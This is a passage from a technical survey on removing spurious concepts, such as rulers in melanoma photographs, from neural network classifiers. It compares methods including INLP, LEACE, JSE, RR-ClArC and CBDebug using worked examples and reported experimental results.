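The proof concerns classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. Suppose one activation measures the irregularity of a lesion's border and another measures the ruler. Two photographs with a ruler have the values (1, 1) and (−1, 3), and two without have (−1, −1) and (1, −3). The ruler activation alone separates the groups with a margin of 1. A classifier that gives both activations the weight 0.71 separates them with a margin of 1.41, so training selects it. The margin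 is larger because the border activation matches the ruler label in the two photographs closest to the ruler-only boundary, (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Kumar and colleagues show that the classifier will use task features, such as the border, whenever they separate the examples closest to the concept-only boundary in this way.

Now suppose a melanoma network looks only at the border and calls a lesion malignant if the value is positive. Projecting out (0.71, 0.71) replaces the border value with

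(border − ruler) / 2

A lesion with a border value of 1 gets the score −1 if its ruler value is 3, and 2 if its ruler value is −3. The network didn't use the ruler before the correction, but now the ruler can change its diagnosis. Later rounds of INLP cannot undo this mixing. Each of them normally shrinks the activations further, so after enough rounds nothing may be left. (In this small example, the average difference between the groups is (0, 4), so projecting it out would have removed only the ruler.)

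To test the theory on trained networks, Kumar and colleagues started with classifiers whose training gave no incentive to use the concept, because it had the same value in every training example. They then ran INLP on data in which the concept and the task label agreed in a fraction κ of the examples, with κ ranging from 0.5 (no correlation) to 1. One classifier predicted whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Two others classified tweets, and the concepts were the author's sex and race. The fourth detected number words in an artificial task, and the concept was sentence length.

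INLP damaged these classifiers, which a good removal method would have left unchanged. Accuracy on the artificial task fell to 50%, no better than guessing, at every κ, and it fell faster at higher κ. The sentence classifier also fell to guessing at every κ except 0.5, and accuracy on the tweets fell below 60% when concept and label were correlated. Stopping INLP early was not safe either. With κ = 0.8 on the artificial task, accuracy began to drop at the 27th step on the researchers' scale, and by then changing the sentence length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

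The classifiers stayed frozen in these experiments, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues retrain the last layer after the projection. Retraining can compensate for features that have shrunk, so the experiments probably exaggerate the damage after a few rounds. But retraining the last layer can't recover features that INLP has deleted.

Kumar and colleagues found similar problems with adversarial removal, which trains the network together with a concept classifier and rewards the network when that classifier fails. For the negation words, it reduced the network's dependence on the concept but did not eliminate it, and for the tweets it made no significant difference. It also made a classifier that had not used the concept start using it. The concept classifier's accuracy does not reliably show whether the concept has been removed, because the task features alone predict the concept correctly in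 a fraction κ of cases. With κ = 0.8, a concept classifier with 80% accuracy may be detecting the concept or only the task label.

They recommend two tests for any removal method. Applied to a classifier that does not use the concept, it should not produce one that does. The corrected classifier should also have a low spuriousness score, which compares its accuracy on examples that break the usual correlation with that of a clean classifier:

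spuriousness = |1 − accuracy of the corrected classifier / accuracy of the clean classifier|

For melanoma, these examples are malignant lesions without a ruler and benign lesions with one. If the corrected network gets 60% of them right and a clean network gets 80%, the score is 0.25. One way to get a clean network is to train it only on photographs without rulers, but it may be a poor standard because it learns from fewer images.

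### A guarantee that depends on the correlation

LEACE doesn't train a classifier, but correlation causes trouble for it too. Let the ruler and border activations r and b each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.8 in the training data, and let r serve as the concept label. The covariance with the concept is (1, 0.8), so LEACE subtracts r from the ruler activation and 0.8r from the border activation. What remains is

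(0, b − 0.8r)

In the training data, b − 0.8r has no correlation with the ruler, so the guarantee holds. But changing the ruler still changes this value. For a lesion with b = 1, the value is 0.2 if r = 1 and 1.8 if r = −1, so the ruler counts as evidence against melanoma in a classifier that uses it. At a clinic where rulers are unrelated to malignancy, the correlation between b − 0.8r and the ruler would be −0.62, and a linear classifier could detect the concept again. Projecting out the average difference leaves the same combination of b and r, apart from its scale.

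INLP fails in another way on these data. Its first classifier could use only the ruler activation, so the first round would leave b intact. But b still predicts rulers because of the correlation, so the next round deletes it. As long as the label predicts the concept, making the concept impossible to decode requires removing information about the label.

In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) observed both problems in simulated activations whose true features they knew. INLP and LEACE removed part of the task feature. After LEACE, they could still reconstruct the spurious feature in test data that lacked the correlation, although they could no longer predict its label. In photographs of birds, where the background usually matched the species, INLP and LEACE did much worse on the common combinations,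 such as land birds on land, than on the rare ones. This would be expected if the usual background now lowers the corrected classifier's score for the species.

### Estimating the task and the concept together

Holstege and colleagues propose to look for the task's directions as well as the concept's. Their method, joint subspace estimation (JSE), trains one linear classifier for the spurious concept and one for the task, and minimises

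loss(concept, w_c) + loss(task, w_t), subject to w_c · w_t = 0

JSE repeats this to find further directions and classes one as spurious only if it passes two tests. The direction must predict the concept better than guessing, and better than it predicts the task. INLP uses only the first kind of test. In the example with b and r, the border activation predicts rulers but predicts malignancy better, so JSE would keep it.

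In 2024 Holstege and colleagues trained models on data with the spurious correlation and tested them on data without it. JSE did better than INLP, LEACE and two other removal methods on the simulated data, on the birds and on hair colour in CelebA, where the spurious concept was sex. Its advantage was largest when the correlation was strong. In detecting contradictions between sentences, where the planted concept was two exclamation marks, JSE only matched the best of the other methods. It did pass Kumar's first test on that task, because accuracy did not fall when the researchers applied it to a language model trained without the exclamation marks. The other methods reduced accuracy more as the correlation grew.

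JSE's weak point is that it requires the directions for the concept and the task to be perpendicular, which was also the problem with "beard" and "goatee". Holstege and colleagues reply that a layer with many dimensions usually has room for perpendicular directions that cover most of both concepts. JSE also needs examples labelled for both the concept and the task. Those labels could instead be used to give rare combinations more weight in training, and Holstege and colleagues found JSE competitive with several such methods but not clearly better. They think its main benefit is showing which directions belong to the concept.

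*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE, a method that does not require an orthogonal projection. Like LEACE, it removes the covariance with the concept, but it also leaves the covariance with the task label unchanged. Suppose the concept's covariance points along (1, 0) and the task's along (0.6, 0.8). An orthogonal projection turns (a₁, a₂) into (0, a₂), while SPLINCE turns it into (0.75a₂, a₂). SPLINCE therefore leaves (0.6, 0.8) unchanged, whereas the orthogonal projection shortens it from length 1 to 0.8.

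Both results contain only a₂, however, so noise in a₂ grows along with the signal, and neither projection restores information that was available only in a₁. A last layer retrained without a penalty on its weights would make the same predictions from either result, so preserving the covariance helps mainly when the later layers stay frozen or when training penalises large weights.

### Changing the training data

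An engineer who can retrain the network may prefer to leave its activations intact and train it not to rely on the artifact. Augmentative class artifact compensation (A-ClArC), also by Anders and colleagues, adds the artifact to training examples of all classes and continues training. The engineer can paste a simple artifact, such as a timestamp, into the images. If the concept is hard to paste, she adds its CAV to the activations and retrains only the later layers, because the CAV would no longer represent the concept if the earlier layers changed.

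In 2020 Anders and colleagues tested pasting on the handwritten digits from their SpRAy experiment, in which some images of one digit had a distinctive colour. When every test image had that colour, some of the uncorrected networks were only 10% accurate. After further training with coloured images in every class, all the networks were about 99% accurate, the same as on the usual test images. On ImageNet, pasting clearly helped with the puzzle pattern and the Chinese characters, helped slightly with the mannequin's head, and hardly helped at all with the two watermarks, which had barely affected the network before correction.

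Adding CAVs to activations during training also made the ImageNet network much more robust, but the test added the same vector that the training had used. A network that is robust to this vector may still rely on the artifact itself, so Anders and colleagues also checked relevance maps. These confirmed the correction for the puzzle pattern and the mannequin, but the network still relied on part of a coloured pattern in pictures of ocarinas, a kind of flute. The puzzle pattern was easiest to unlearn at the input, and the mannequin's head was easiest to unlearn in a late layer.

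A-ClArC requires someone to identify the artifact first. *Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) presents DISC, a method that both searches for spurious concepts and reduces the model's reliance on them. It divides the training images into groups, called environments, and uses concept vectors to measure each concept's effect in every group. If "bed" strongly raises the output for "cat" in one group but barely affects it in another, DISC treats "bed" as a likely spurious concept. It then mixes pictures of beds into the training images, so that beds no longer predict one class, and repeats the process.

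DISC can choose only from its list of concepts, and instability is an imperfect sign of a shortcut. If every clinic lays rulers beside malignant lesions, the ruler's effect may be the same in all groups, so DISC would miss it. The effect of a real sign of melanoma could also vary between groups because the sign is easier to see in some photographs. A dermatologist would still have to check the concepts DISC selected before anyone changes the data.

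### Penalising the output's response

In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) put the correction in the training objective. Their method, RR-ClArC, adds the penalty from the comparison of filters and patterns to the usual classification loss and extends it to several classes:

λ [∇(m · h(a)) · v]²

Here h(a) is the list of logits for all classes, m contains one weight per class, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If m is 1 for one class and 0 for the others, the penalty applies only to that class's response to v. To correct all classes, the researchers randomly set each entry of m to 1 or −1 for each image, because effects on different classes could otherwise cancel out in the sum.

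This choice of classes matters when a concept is spurious for one class and useful for another. In one experiment, the spurious concept was a timestamp on photographs of tench, a kind of fish. A-ClArC and P-ClArC made the network less accurate on classes such as "digital clock", for which displayed numbers are good evidence. RR-ClArC, applied only to "tench", barely changed accuracy on those classes.

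Dreyer and colleagues compared the three methods on four datasets. They brightened hand X-rays of one age group, hid a message in the lowest bits of the pixel values in skin photographs, and put the timestamp on ImageNet pictures. The artifact in CelebA was already in the data, where people with visible collars are rarely blond. All three methods used pattern-based CAVs from the last convolutional layer. Each cell gives the percent accuracy on clean images, then on images with the artifact. For CelebA, the first number is the accuracy on the ordinary test set.

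| Dataset and network | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | A-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, VGG-16 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.9 / 77.4 | 77.8 / 69.0 | 78.8 / 77.7 |
| Hand X-rays, ResNet-18 | 75.1 / 46.3 | 75.0 / 70.7 | 74.8 / 57.4 | 71.1 / 74.2 |
| Hand X-rays, EfficientNet-B0 | 78.2 / 44.3 | 65.2 / 35.1 | 78.0 / 54.2 | 77.6 / 70.3 |
| Skin (ISIC 2019), VGG-16 | 76.2 / 34.9 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 75.2 / 49.5 | 74.3 / 57.0 |
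| Skin (ISIC 2019), ResNet-18 | 81.8 / 56.8 | 60.8 / 59.9 | 77.1 / 65.0 | 78.5 / 71.2 |
| Skin (ISIC 2019), EfficientNet-B0 | 84.2 / 62.9 | 19.7 / 29.6 | 77.7 / 72.8 | 78.7 / 75.6 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 68.7 / 43.5 | 68.3 / 62.6 | 67.7 / 60.9 | 68.5 / 62.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 66.7 / 52.9 | 67.0 / 61.7 | 65.0 / 63.3 | 66.5 / 64.0 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B0 | 73.9 / 53.2 | 74.1 / 54.6 | 71.4 / 69.9 | 73.9 / 70.8 |
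| CelebA, VGG-16 | 93.7 / 82.8 | 56.6 / 60.8 | 93.0 / 90.4 | 93.6 / 92.6 |
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 96.8 / 58.3 | 96.5 / 64.4 | 96.1 / 62.9 | 95.8 / 75.3 |
| CelebA, EfficientNet-B0 | 96.6 / 58.3 | 96.8 / 55.0 | 96.7 / 60.6 | 92.0 / 77.6 |

RR-ClArC raised accuracy on images with the artifact by 10 to 28 percentage points and had the highest value in every row, tied with P-ClArC in one. It lowered accuracy on clean images by 0 to 5.5 points. The results varied far more for P-ClArC, which the researchers applied after ordinary fine-tuning with no further training. It nearly matched RR-ClArC on the X-rays with VGG-16 but reduced EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on clean skin photographs from 84.2% to 19.7%. Clean images probably varied a good deal along v in that network, contrary to the method's assumption.

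Dreyer and colleagues also tested an older method that penalises the network's sensitivity to marked pixels. It helped with timestamps and collars, which occupy a definite place in the image, but did little against brightness. For collars with EfficientNet-B0, its accuracies of 95.4% and 75.6% are arguably a better compromise than RR-ClArC's 92.0% and 77.6%. But the older method requires someone to mark the artifact's pixels, while RR-ClArC needs only a label for each image.

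The researchers planted three of the four artifacts, and they increased the timestamp's influence by also adding it to a few images from all classes and labelling those "tench". The gains are therefore likely to be smaller for weaker natural artifacts, such as the band-aids in the skin photographs. Like TCAV's derivative, the penalty covers only tiny changes along v, so engineers still have to test the corrected network on images that contain the artifact, as Dreyer and colleagues did.

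### Correcting only the images that need it

P-ClArC's losses on clean images are avoidable in principle, since most of those images contain nothing to correct. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) applies the projection only under certain conditions, such as when a detector finds the artifact or when the network predicts the class associated with it. The researchers tested this on cartoon birds and ISIC 2019 and reported that it reduced accuracy less than constant projection did and kept reliance on the artifacts low.

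Applying the projection only to images that a detector flags could avoid much of the damage to the ResNet-18 for skin photographs. Projecting every image lowered its performance on clean images by 21 points. If a detector wrongly flagged 10% of clean images, and the projection did the same damage to these as to the rest, the drop would be about 2 points. But every artifact the detector misses goes uncorrected, so the engineer has to balance false alarms against misses. The detector can use a filter, which is better for detecting the artifact, and the projection can use a pattern, which is better for removing it.

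A reactive correction still deletes useful information from the flagged images. If rulers usually lie beside large lesions and v partly represents size, the network will have less information about size when it classifies those lesions. This loss could have little effect on overall accuracy if few photographs show a ruler.

### When a spurious feature helps

Removing a spurious feature can make a model worse, even if the removal affects nothing else. Khani and Liang (2021), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, proved this for linear models with more weights than training examples. Many different sets of weights then fit the training data perfectly. The usual training methods find the set with the smallest sum of squares, and removing a feature changes which set that is.

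In a small example of this effect, the correct output is z₁ + z₂ + z₃, and a spurious feature s equals z₁ + z₂ − z₃. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = z₃ = 0, so the output and s are both 1. Without s, the smallest weights that fit are 1 for z₁ and 0 for the rest. With s, they are 0.5 for both z₁ and s, and 0 for the rest.

Suppose that only z₂ is 1 in one group of patients, A, and only z₃ is 1 in another, B, so the correct output is 1 in both. The model without s predicts 0 for everyone, an error of 1. The model with s predicts 0.5 for group A and −0.5 for group B, so its errors are 0.5 and 1.5. Removing s therefore doubles the error in group A and reduces it in group B. If 90% of patients belong to group A, the average error rises from 0.6 to 1. The training data contained no information about z₂ and z₃, and s happened to stand in for z₂ correctly and for z₃ wrongly.

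Khani and Liang also showed that removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy when the feature is equally common in every class, and can make a model rely more on other spurious features. They found similar results for non-linear models in experiments on toxic comments and CelebA. As a remedy, they suggest using the full model to label additional data, then using those labels to train a model that ignores the spurious feature.

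Some shortcuts should still be removed despite this result. A ruler that raises accuracy at the hospital that supplied the data may be useless or harmful as a cue elsewhere, and some features are unacceptable however well they predict. But the engineer should report accuracy for each group before and after removal, including groups unrelated to the artifact, because worst-group accuracy can rise while most patients get worse predictions.

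### Erasing concepts to test what a prediction needs

Researchers also erase concepts to explain a network they don't intend to change. If erasing "ruler" changes the prediction, they conclude that the prediction depended on the ruler. Testing one concept at a time can miss combinations. If an image shows both a ruler and an irregular border, and either is enough for the network to predict "malignant", erasing only one of them won't change the prediction.

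Canizales and colleagues search for such combinations. An abductive explanation is a smallest set of concepts that keeps the prediction the same when every other concept on the list is erased. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set whose erasure changes the prediction. In the example, {ruler} and {border} are both abductive explanations, and {ruler, border} is the contrastive one.

With 300 concepts, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible sets to check. To make the search manageable, the researchers assume that restoring an erased concept never changes the original prediction to a different one. Checking a set then takes only one run of the network's upper part, but a complete search is still impossible for long lists of concepts. The researchers take the concept vectors from the text encoder of CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in the same space, so they don't need to collect examples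 of each concept.

The method plausibly suggested that the network may use shortcuts. "Forest" was enough to keep the prediction for some correctly classified images of deer, as was "harbour" for some images of ships. But a vector computed from captions about forests might also respond to the animals that live there, and the network may be combining "forest" with something that isn't on the list.

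The results also depended on the erasure method. The researchers compared LEACE with SPLiCE, which rebuilds the activations from a few concept vectors, and with their own method, which removes the chosen concepts while keeping the strength of all the others. For correctly classified cars in a ResNet-18, the same search algorithm found an average of 3.0 contrastive explanations per image with LEACE, 8.0 with their own method and 16.4 with SPLiCE. Part of this difference may come from the limited search time, since LEACE is slow. In VGG-19 networks, rebuilding the activations with SPLiCE often changed the prediction before any concept was erased, so the researchers left SPLiCE out of those tests.

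Kumar and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2022 to amnesic probing, which uses INLP in the same way to test single concepts. Their clean classifiers did not use the concept but still lost accuracy after INLP, so amnesic probing would have wrongly indicated that they relied on it. A contrastive explanation containing "ruler" could be wrong for the same reason if erasing the ruler also damages the border information. An auditor could check this by running the same erasure on a network trained only on photographs without rulers. If that network's predictions change about as often, the explanation is not evidence that the original network relies on the ruler.

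## Removing concepts from models built on a concept layer

Erasing the concept "ruler" from an ordinary network may also damage the network's information about borders. In a concept bottleneck model, a dermatologist who doesn't want the diagnosis to depend on rulers can set the weight of the ruler concept to zero. But rulers may still affect the diagnosis if the scores for other concepts respond to them.

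### Correcting one prediction and editing the model

In the melanoma model from the first section, "ruler" had a weight of 1.0 for "malignant", and one photograph had a ruler score of 0.8 and a logit of 2.9. Suppose the photograph shows no ruler and the model mistook some hairs for one. The dermatologist can change the score to 0, which lowers the logit to 2.1. This correction is called a test-time intervention. Hu, Ren and colleagues (2024) point out in *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* that it doesn't fix the part of the model that computes the scores, which can make similar errors on new photographs.

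If the photograph does show a ruler, the score of 0.8 is reasonable and the problem is the weight. The dermatologist could still improve the diagnosis by entering a false score, but she would have to do so for every photograph with a ruler. Setting the weight to zero removes the ruler's direct contribution for all patients. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) calls a change to one image's scores a local edit and a change to the model's weights a global edit.

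### How a deleted concept can survive

A global edit can fail because of leakage, where a concept's score carries information about more than the concept it is named after. Suppose the score for "irregular border" rises by 0.3 whenever a ruler is visible, and the weights are 1.0 for "ruler" and 2.0 for "irregular border". A ruler that raises the "ruler" score from 0 to 1 then adds 1.0 + 2.0 × 0.3 = 1.6 to the logit. After the dermatologist deletes "ruler", a visible ruler still adds 0.6 through the border score, but the model's list of weights doesn't show this.

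*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports two measures of leakage. Concept-task leakage is the extra information a predicted concept carries about the label, compared with the concept's true value. Inter-concept leakage is the extra information two predicted concepts carry about each other. In a test with one training run per model, an ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052 and 0.012 on these measures, and a probabilistic variant scored 0.108 and 0.041. Another model scored almost zero on both, but only because it predicts the label from the image instead of the concept scores, so low leakage doesn't guarantee that deleting a concept will work.

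Even accurate concept scores can leak, meaning that they contain information about the class that the concepts themselves don't. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) tests for this by training linear classifiers on the concepts whose true labels correlate least with the class, once with the model's scores and once with the true labels. If the scores predict the class better than the true labels do, the scores are leaking.

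One partial remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before predicting the class, as in the hard concept bottleneck models that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. Rounded scores can carry less extra information. But if a ruler in the image moves the border score from 0.4 to 0.7, the rounded score changes from 0 to 1, so rounding increases the ruler's influence.

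Some models also have a direct path from the image to the class that bypasses the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats these paths as another source of leakage and notes that removing them can make predictions substantially worse. This trade-off between leakage and accuracy arose in the development of post-hoc concept bottleneck models.

### Pruning a post-hoc concept bottleneck model

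A post-hoc model reuses an existing network. It scores an image for a concept by taking the dot product of the image's activations with the concept's CAV and dividing by the CAV's squared length. Yuksekgonul and colleagues train a linear layer to predict the class from these scores, with a penalty that keeps most weights at zero. For concepts without example images, they use vectors from CLIP's text encoder.

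The list of concepts may be too short for the task. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the original network was 70.1% accurate and the concept model 52.0%. The researchers therefore offer a hybrid model, which adds a residual part, a second linear layer that uses all the activations to predict what the concepts miss. The hybrid was 68.0% accurate. The residual part has no named concepts, so a user can't delete "dog" from it.

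The researchers tested editing on MetaShift, a dataset that groups photographs of an object by what else they show. In each of ten scenarios, the model learned five classes, and the training photographs of one class also showed a misleading object. For example, every training photograph of a table also showed a dog, while the test photographs of tables showed cats. They pruned the model by setting the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero.

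Pruning also reduces the class's total weight, which puts the class at a disadvantage against the other four. In a second version, the researchers therefore normalised the remaining positive weights, scaling them up to restore the total. If "table" has weights of 3 for "dog", 2 for "wood" and 1 for "chair", pruning "dog" leaves 2 and 1, and normalisation doubles them to 4 and 2. The table shows accuracy on the affected class, with gains in percentage points.

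| Model | Before editing | Pruning | Pruning and normalisation | Fine-tuning on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | 65.6% | +2.9 | +9.3 | +20.2 |
| With residual part | 65.7% | +1.7 | +5.8 | +19.0 |

With normalisation, the edit achieved almost half the gain of fine-tuning, without using any images from the test domain. In the hybrid model, it achieved less than a third. Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute the difference to information about the spurious concept that remains in the residual part.

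Most of the gain in the concept-only model came from normalisation. Pruning alone lowered accuracy in three of the ten scenarios, though a class had at most 50 test photographs, so a single photograph could change the result by two points or more. Normalisation also makes the model more likely to predict "table" for any photograph, which would raise accuracy on tables even if the change had nothing to do with dogs. Rescaling the weights without pruning "dog" would show how much of the gain comes from this shift towards "table".

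### Letting users choose what to prune

In these scenarios the researchers knew which concept to delete. They also ran a study with 30 machine-learning practitioners and researchers who did not know this. In each of nine new scenarios, participants saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and removed those they thought might prevent the model from working well on new images. On average they removed 3.65 concepts in 34 seconds.

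Every participant improved the models' average accuracy on the affected classes, and eight improved it in all nine scenarios. The mean gain was 9.9 points for concept-only models. Removing the same number of concepts at random lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, so the gain depended on which concepts the participants removed. Using the test images to choose the best of the same ten concepts to remove gained 12.0 points, only slightly more than the participants achieved without those images.

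The edits to the hybrid model raised accuracy on keyboards, which always appeared with cats in training, from 52.0% to 78.8%, with little loss on other classes. Keyboards made up a fifth of the test images, so this gain alone would have raised overall accuracy by 5.4 points. Overall accuracy rose by 4.7 points, so the other classes lost less than one point on average.

Hybrid models gained 9.4 points in this study, almost as much as concept-only models. So the residual part doesn't always limit the gain from removing concepts, but the two experiments used different concept lists, which makes it hard to say why their results differ. The task was also easier than a medical audit would be. The instructions told participants which class to examine and suggested removing unrelated concepts, and most people can see that a cat is not part of a keyboard.

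### Turning deleted concepts into labels for images

Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, argue that deleting spurious concepts is only the first step. The remaining concepts may carry information about the deleted ones, and a model that relied heavily on backgrounds may never have learned to classify birds by their own features. Retraining could help it learn, but backgrounds still predict the labels in the original training data.

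Their method, CBDebug, uses the rejected concepts to change how much each training image counts. When a user marks "lake" and "forest" as spurious, CBDebug looks up the model's scores for these concepts in every training image. The scores serve as approximate labels for the background, so nobody has to label it by hand.

It then uses permutation weighting to break the link between these scores and the class. It makes a copy of the dataset in which the class labels are randomly shuffled among the images, so that backgrounds no longer predict the class. A classifier learns to estimate the probability η that a combination of scores and class comes from the shuffled copy. Each image gets the weight

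u = η / (1 − η)

Images with combinations that are rarer in the real data than in the shuffled data get weights above 1.

For example, suppose half the images show waterbirds and half show landbirds. Waterbirds on water and landbirds on land each make up 0.4 of the images, while waterbirds on land and landbirds on water each make up 0.1. After shuffling, each combination makes up 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

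| Group | Real share | Shuffled share | η | Weight | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.385 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| Waterbird on land | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.714 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Landbird on water | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.714 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Landbird on land | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.385 | 0.625 | 0.25 |

The background is now independent of the class. The four groups become equal only because both classes and both backgrounds are equally common in this example. In general, the weights make the marked scores independent of the class without changing how common each score or class is.

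Very large weights can make training unstable because a few images dominate it, so CBDebug also alters images with low weights. It converts each image's weight into the probability that it alters the image, which in the example is 1 for the common groups and 0 for the rare ones. In a post-hoc model, it blends the photograph with a picture of a randomly chosen marked concept, at a ratio of three to one, and keeps the class label. Blending forest into a photograph of a waterbird on a lake weakens the correlation, but the random choice might add more lake instead, which has no such effect.

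### Results on Waterbirds

The Waterbirds dataset was made to test reliance on backgrounds. In its 4,795 training images, about 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and about 95% of the landbirds on land. Enouen and Galhotra used it to compare a post-hoc concept bottleneck model with PIP-Net, a network whose concepts are recurring image patches. Six computer science graduate students marked the spurious concepts in both models, choosing from a list of words for the post-hoc model and from groups of ten similar patches for PIP-Net.

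The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with standard deviations over three training runs for the original models and six user sessions for the rest.

| Method | Post-hoc model | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 71.9 ± 2.7 |
| Removal alone | 13.9 ± 15.8 | 74.4 ± 2.2 |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 33.2 ± 6.4 | 72.5 ± 1.0 |
| Reweighting without altered images | 55.6 ± 15.2 | 74.2 ± 4.8 |
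| Altered images without reweighting | 25.9 ± 11.4 | 75.5 ± 2.9 |
| CBDebug | 51.9 ± 16.2 | 79.4 ± 4.3 |

Removal alone helped PIP-Net slightly but hurt the post-hoc model. Enouen and Galhotra suspect this is because the post-hoc model uses only 10 to 30 concepts, so removing the background concepts leaves it with few others, while PIP-Net has 100 to 200.

In the post-hoc model, CBDebug beat ordinary retraining by 18.7 points, but results varied widely between sessions. The standard error of the difference would be about 7 points if the six sessions were independent, but they weren't fully independent because pairs of users edited the same trained model. Reweighting alone had a higher mean than the full method in this model. For PIP-Net, the full method did better than either of its parts.

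Even after CBDebug, the post-hoc model's worst-group accuracy was far below its average accuracy of 73.6%. The weights may explain part of this gap. With perfect knowledge of the backgrounds, permutation weighting would give waterbirds on land a weight of about 14.7 and waterbirds on water about 0.27. For one randomly selected user, the average weights were 7.1 and 0.6. With those weights, about 61% of waterbirds and 12% of landbirds still have water backgrounds. The marked scores probably capture the background imperfectly, so making them independent of the class leaves some correlation between background and class.

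Ordinary retraining led the post-hoc model to use new background concepts. Its most important concepts for waterbirds originally included "beach", "harbor" and "lake". After users removed such concepts and the researchers retrained the last layer, "water" appeared among the top five for waterbirds and "bamboo" among the top five for landbirds. After CBDebug, the top concepts, such as "duck-like body" and "hooked seabird beak", all described birds. These names are encouraging but don't prove that backgrounds no longer affect the model's predictions, because a vector for "duck-like body" may also respond to water.

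The researchers also tested a version of MetaShift in which the models distinguish cats from dogs and the spurious concept is whether the scene is indoors. CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 84.5% to 89.3% in the post-hoc model and from 52.4% to 57.3% in PIP-Net. Here too, ordinary retraining replaced one indoor concept, "bookcase", with another, "bedroom".

Some of the benefit may be available without expert feedback. Learning from Failure, a method that gives more weight to images that a deliberately biased model does poorly on, raised PIP-Net's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 75.4%. CBDebug reached 79.4% and lets an expert decide what to remove, but experts have to agree on the decision. Agreement between two users of the same post-hoc model averaged only 51.4% on Waterbirds and 44.8% on MetaShift.

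### A language model as the judge

Enouen and Galhotra also replaced the users with GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old language model at the time. Their prompt defined a concept as spurious if it is not a physical attribute of the object and may be correlated with the label because of bias in the data. On average, the model removed more concepts than people did.

On Waterbirds, the post-hoc model's worst-group accuracy was 2.5% after removal alone, 38.0% after ordinary retraining and 58.3% after CBDebug. The CBDebug figure is slightly higher than the 51.9% with human users, but the difference is well within the variation between sessions. On CelebA, where the model predicts hair colour and the spurious concept is sex, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. CBDebug removed the concept "male face", but the new top concepts for dark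 hair included "granite", "mirror" and "house", which a person would not accept as an explanation.

For skin photographs, correcting the model raised its AUC from 39.3% to 58.0%, with a standard deviation of 11.6 points, on test sets designed to reveal reliance on artifacts such as rulers and ink. The corrected model still did little better than guessing, which gives 50%.

Lakes and bamboo are easy to judge by the prompt's definition, but medical cases can be harder. HMA, the aneurysm that the doctor wanted to count less towards mild eye disease, is a physical attribute of the retina, so the language model would probably keep it. A human expert couldn't make the doctor's correction through CBDebug either, because CBDebug treats a marked concept as spurious for every class.

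### Forbidding image patches

ProtoPDebug lets a user give feedback about a single class. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli et al., 2022) introduced it for networks that compare parts of an image with learned prototypes, such as a wing or a beak. Each class has its own prototypes. The user inspects the training images that activate a prototype most strongly and marks those where it responds to something irrelevant. The user can forbid snow for the class "wolf" and still allow it for "winter".

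The method cuts out the marked patches and adds a forgetting loss to the training objective. This loss takes the highest activation of each class's prototypes on any patch the user has forbidden, then averages these values over the classes. A remembering loss does the reverse for patches the user wants to keep. After fine-tuning, the user inspects the prototypes again, and the process repeats until she finds no more problems. Marking one patch covers every image in which it appears, whereas older methods require someone to mark the irrelevant pixels in each image.

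One of the activation functions that the method can use depends on the distance d between prototype and patch:

activation = log(d² + 1) − log(d² + ε)

With ε = 0.0001, a prototype identical to a forbidden patch has an activation of 9.2, but one at a distance of 1 has an activation of only 0.7. Training can therefore remove most of the penalty by moving the prototype a short way, perhaps to a different-looking patch of water. Detecting water still helps the model fit the training data, and CBDebug's weights reduce that incentive.

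This may be why ProtoPDebug had no effect in Enouen and Galhotra's comparison. PIP-Net's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 71.6% with the forgetting loss and 71.9% without it, and on MetaShift it was 52.4% either way. But users in that comparison marked concepts only once, while Bontempelli and colleagues designed the method for repeated rounds, in which a user could also forbid the new patch of water. They report that it did better than earlier debugging methods in their own tests.

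### Editing without retraining

Retraining can take hours, so Hu and colleagues estimate its result instead. They use influence functions, a statistical tool for calculating how a trained model's parameters θ would change if part of the training data were missing:

θ_new ≈ θ + H⁻¹g

Here g is the gradient of the loss on the removed data, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. For example, suppose a model has one parameter θ, and its loss is ½(θ − z)² for each data point z. If the data are 1, 2 and 9, the best θ is their average, 4. To remove 9, we use g = 4 − 9 = −5 and H = 3, which gives an estimate of 4 − 5/3 ≈ 2.33. The correct value is 1.5, the average of 1 and 2. The estimate is much better when the removed data are a small part of a large dataset.

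The method can remove training images, correct concept labels, or delete a concept. Deleting a concept changes the number of scores, so the researchers keep the deleted concept's place in the model and fill it with zeros. They then update the part that computes the scores, and use the new scores to update the part that predicts the class. Finally, they remove the zeros.

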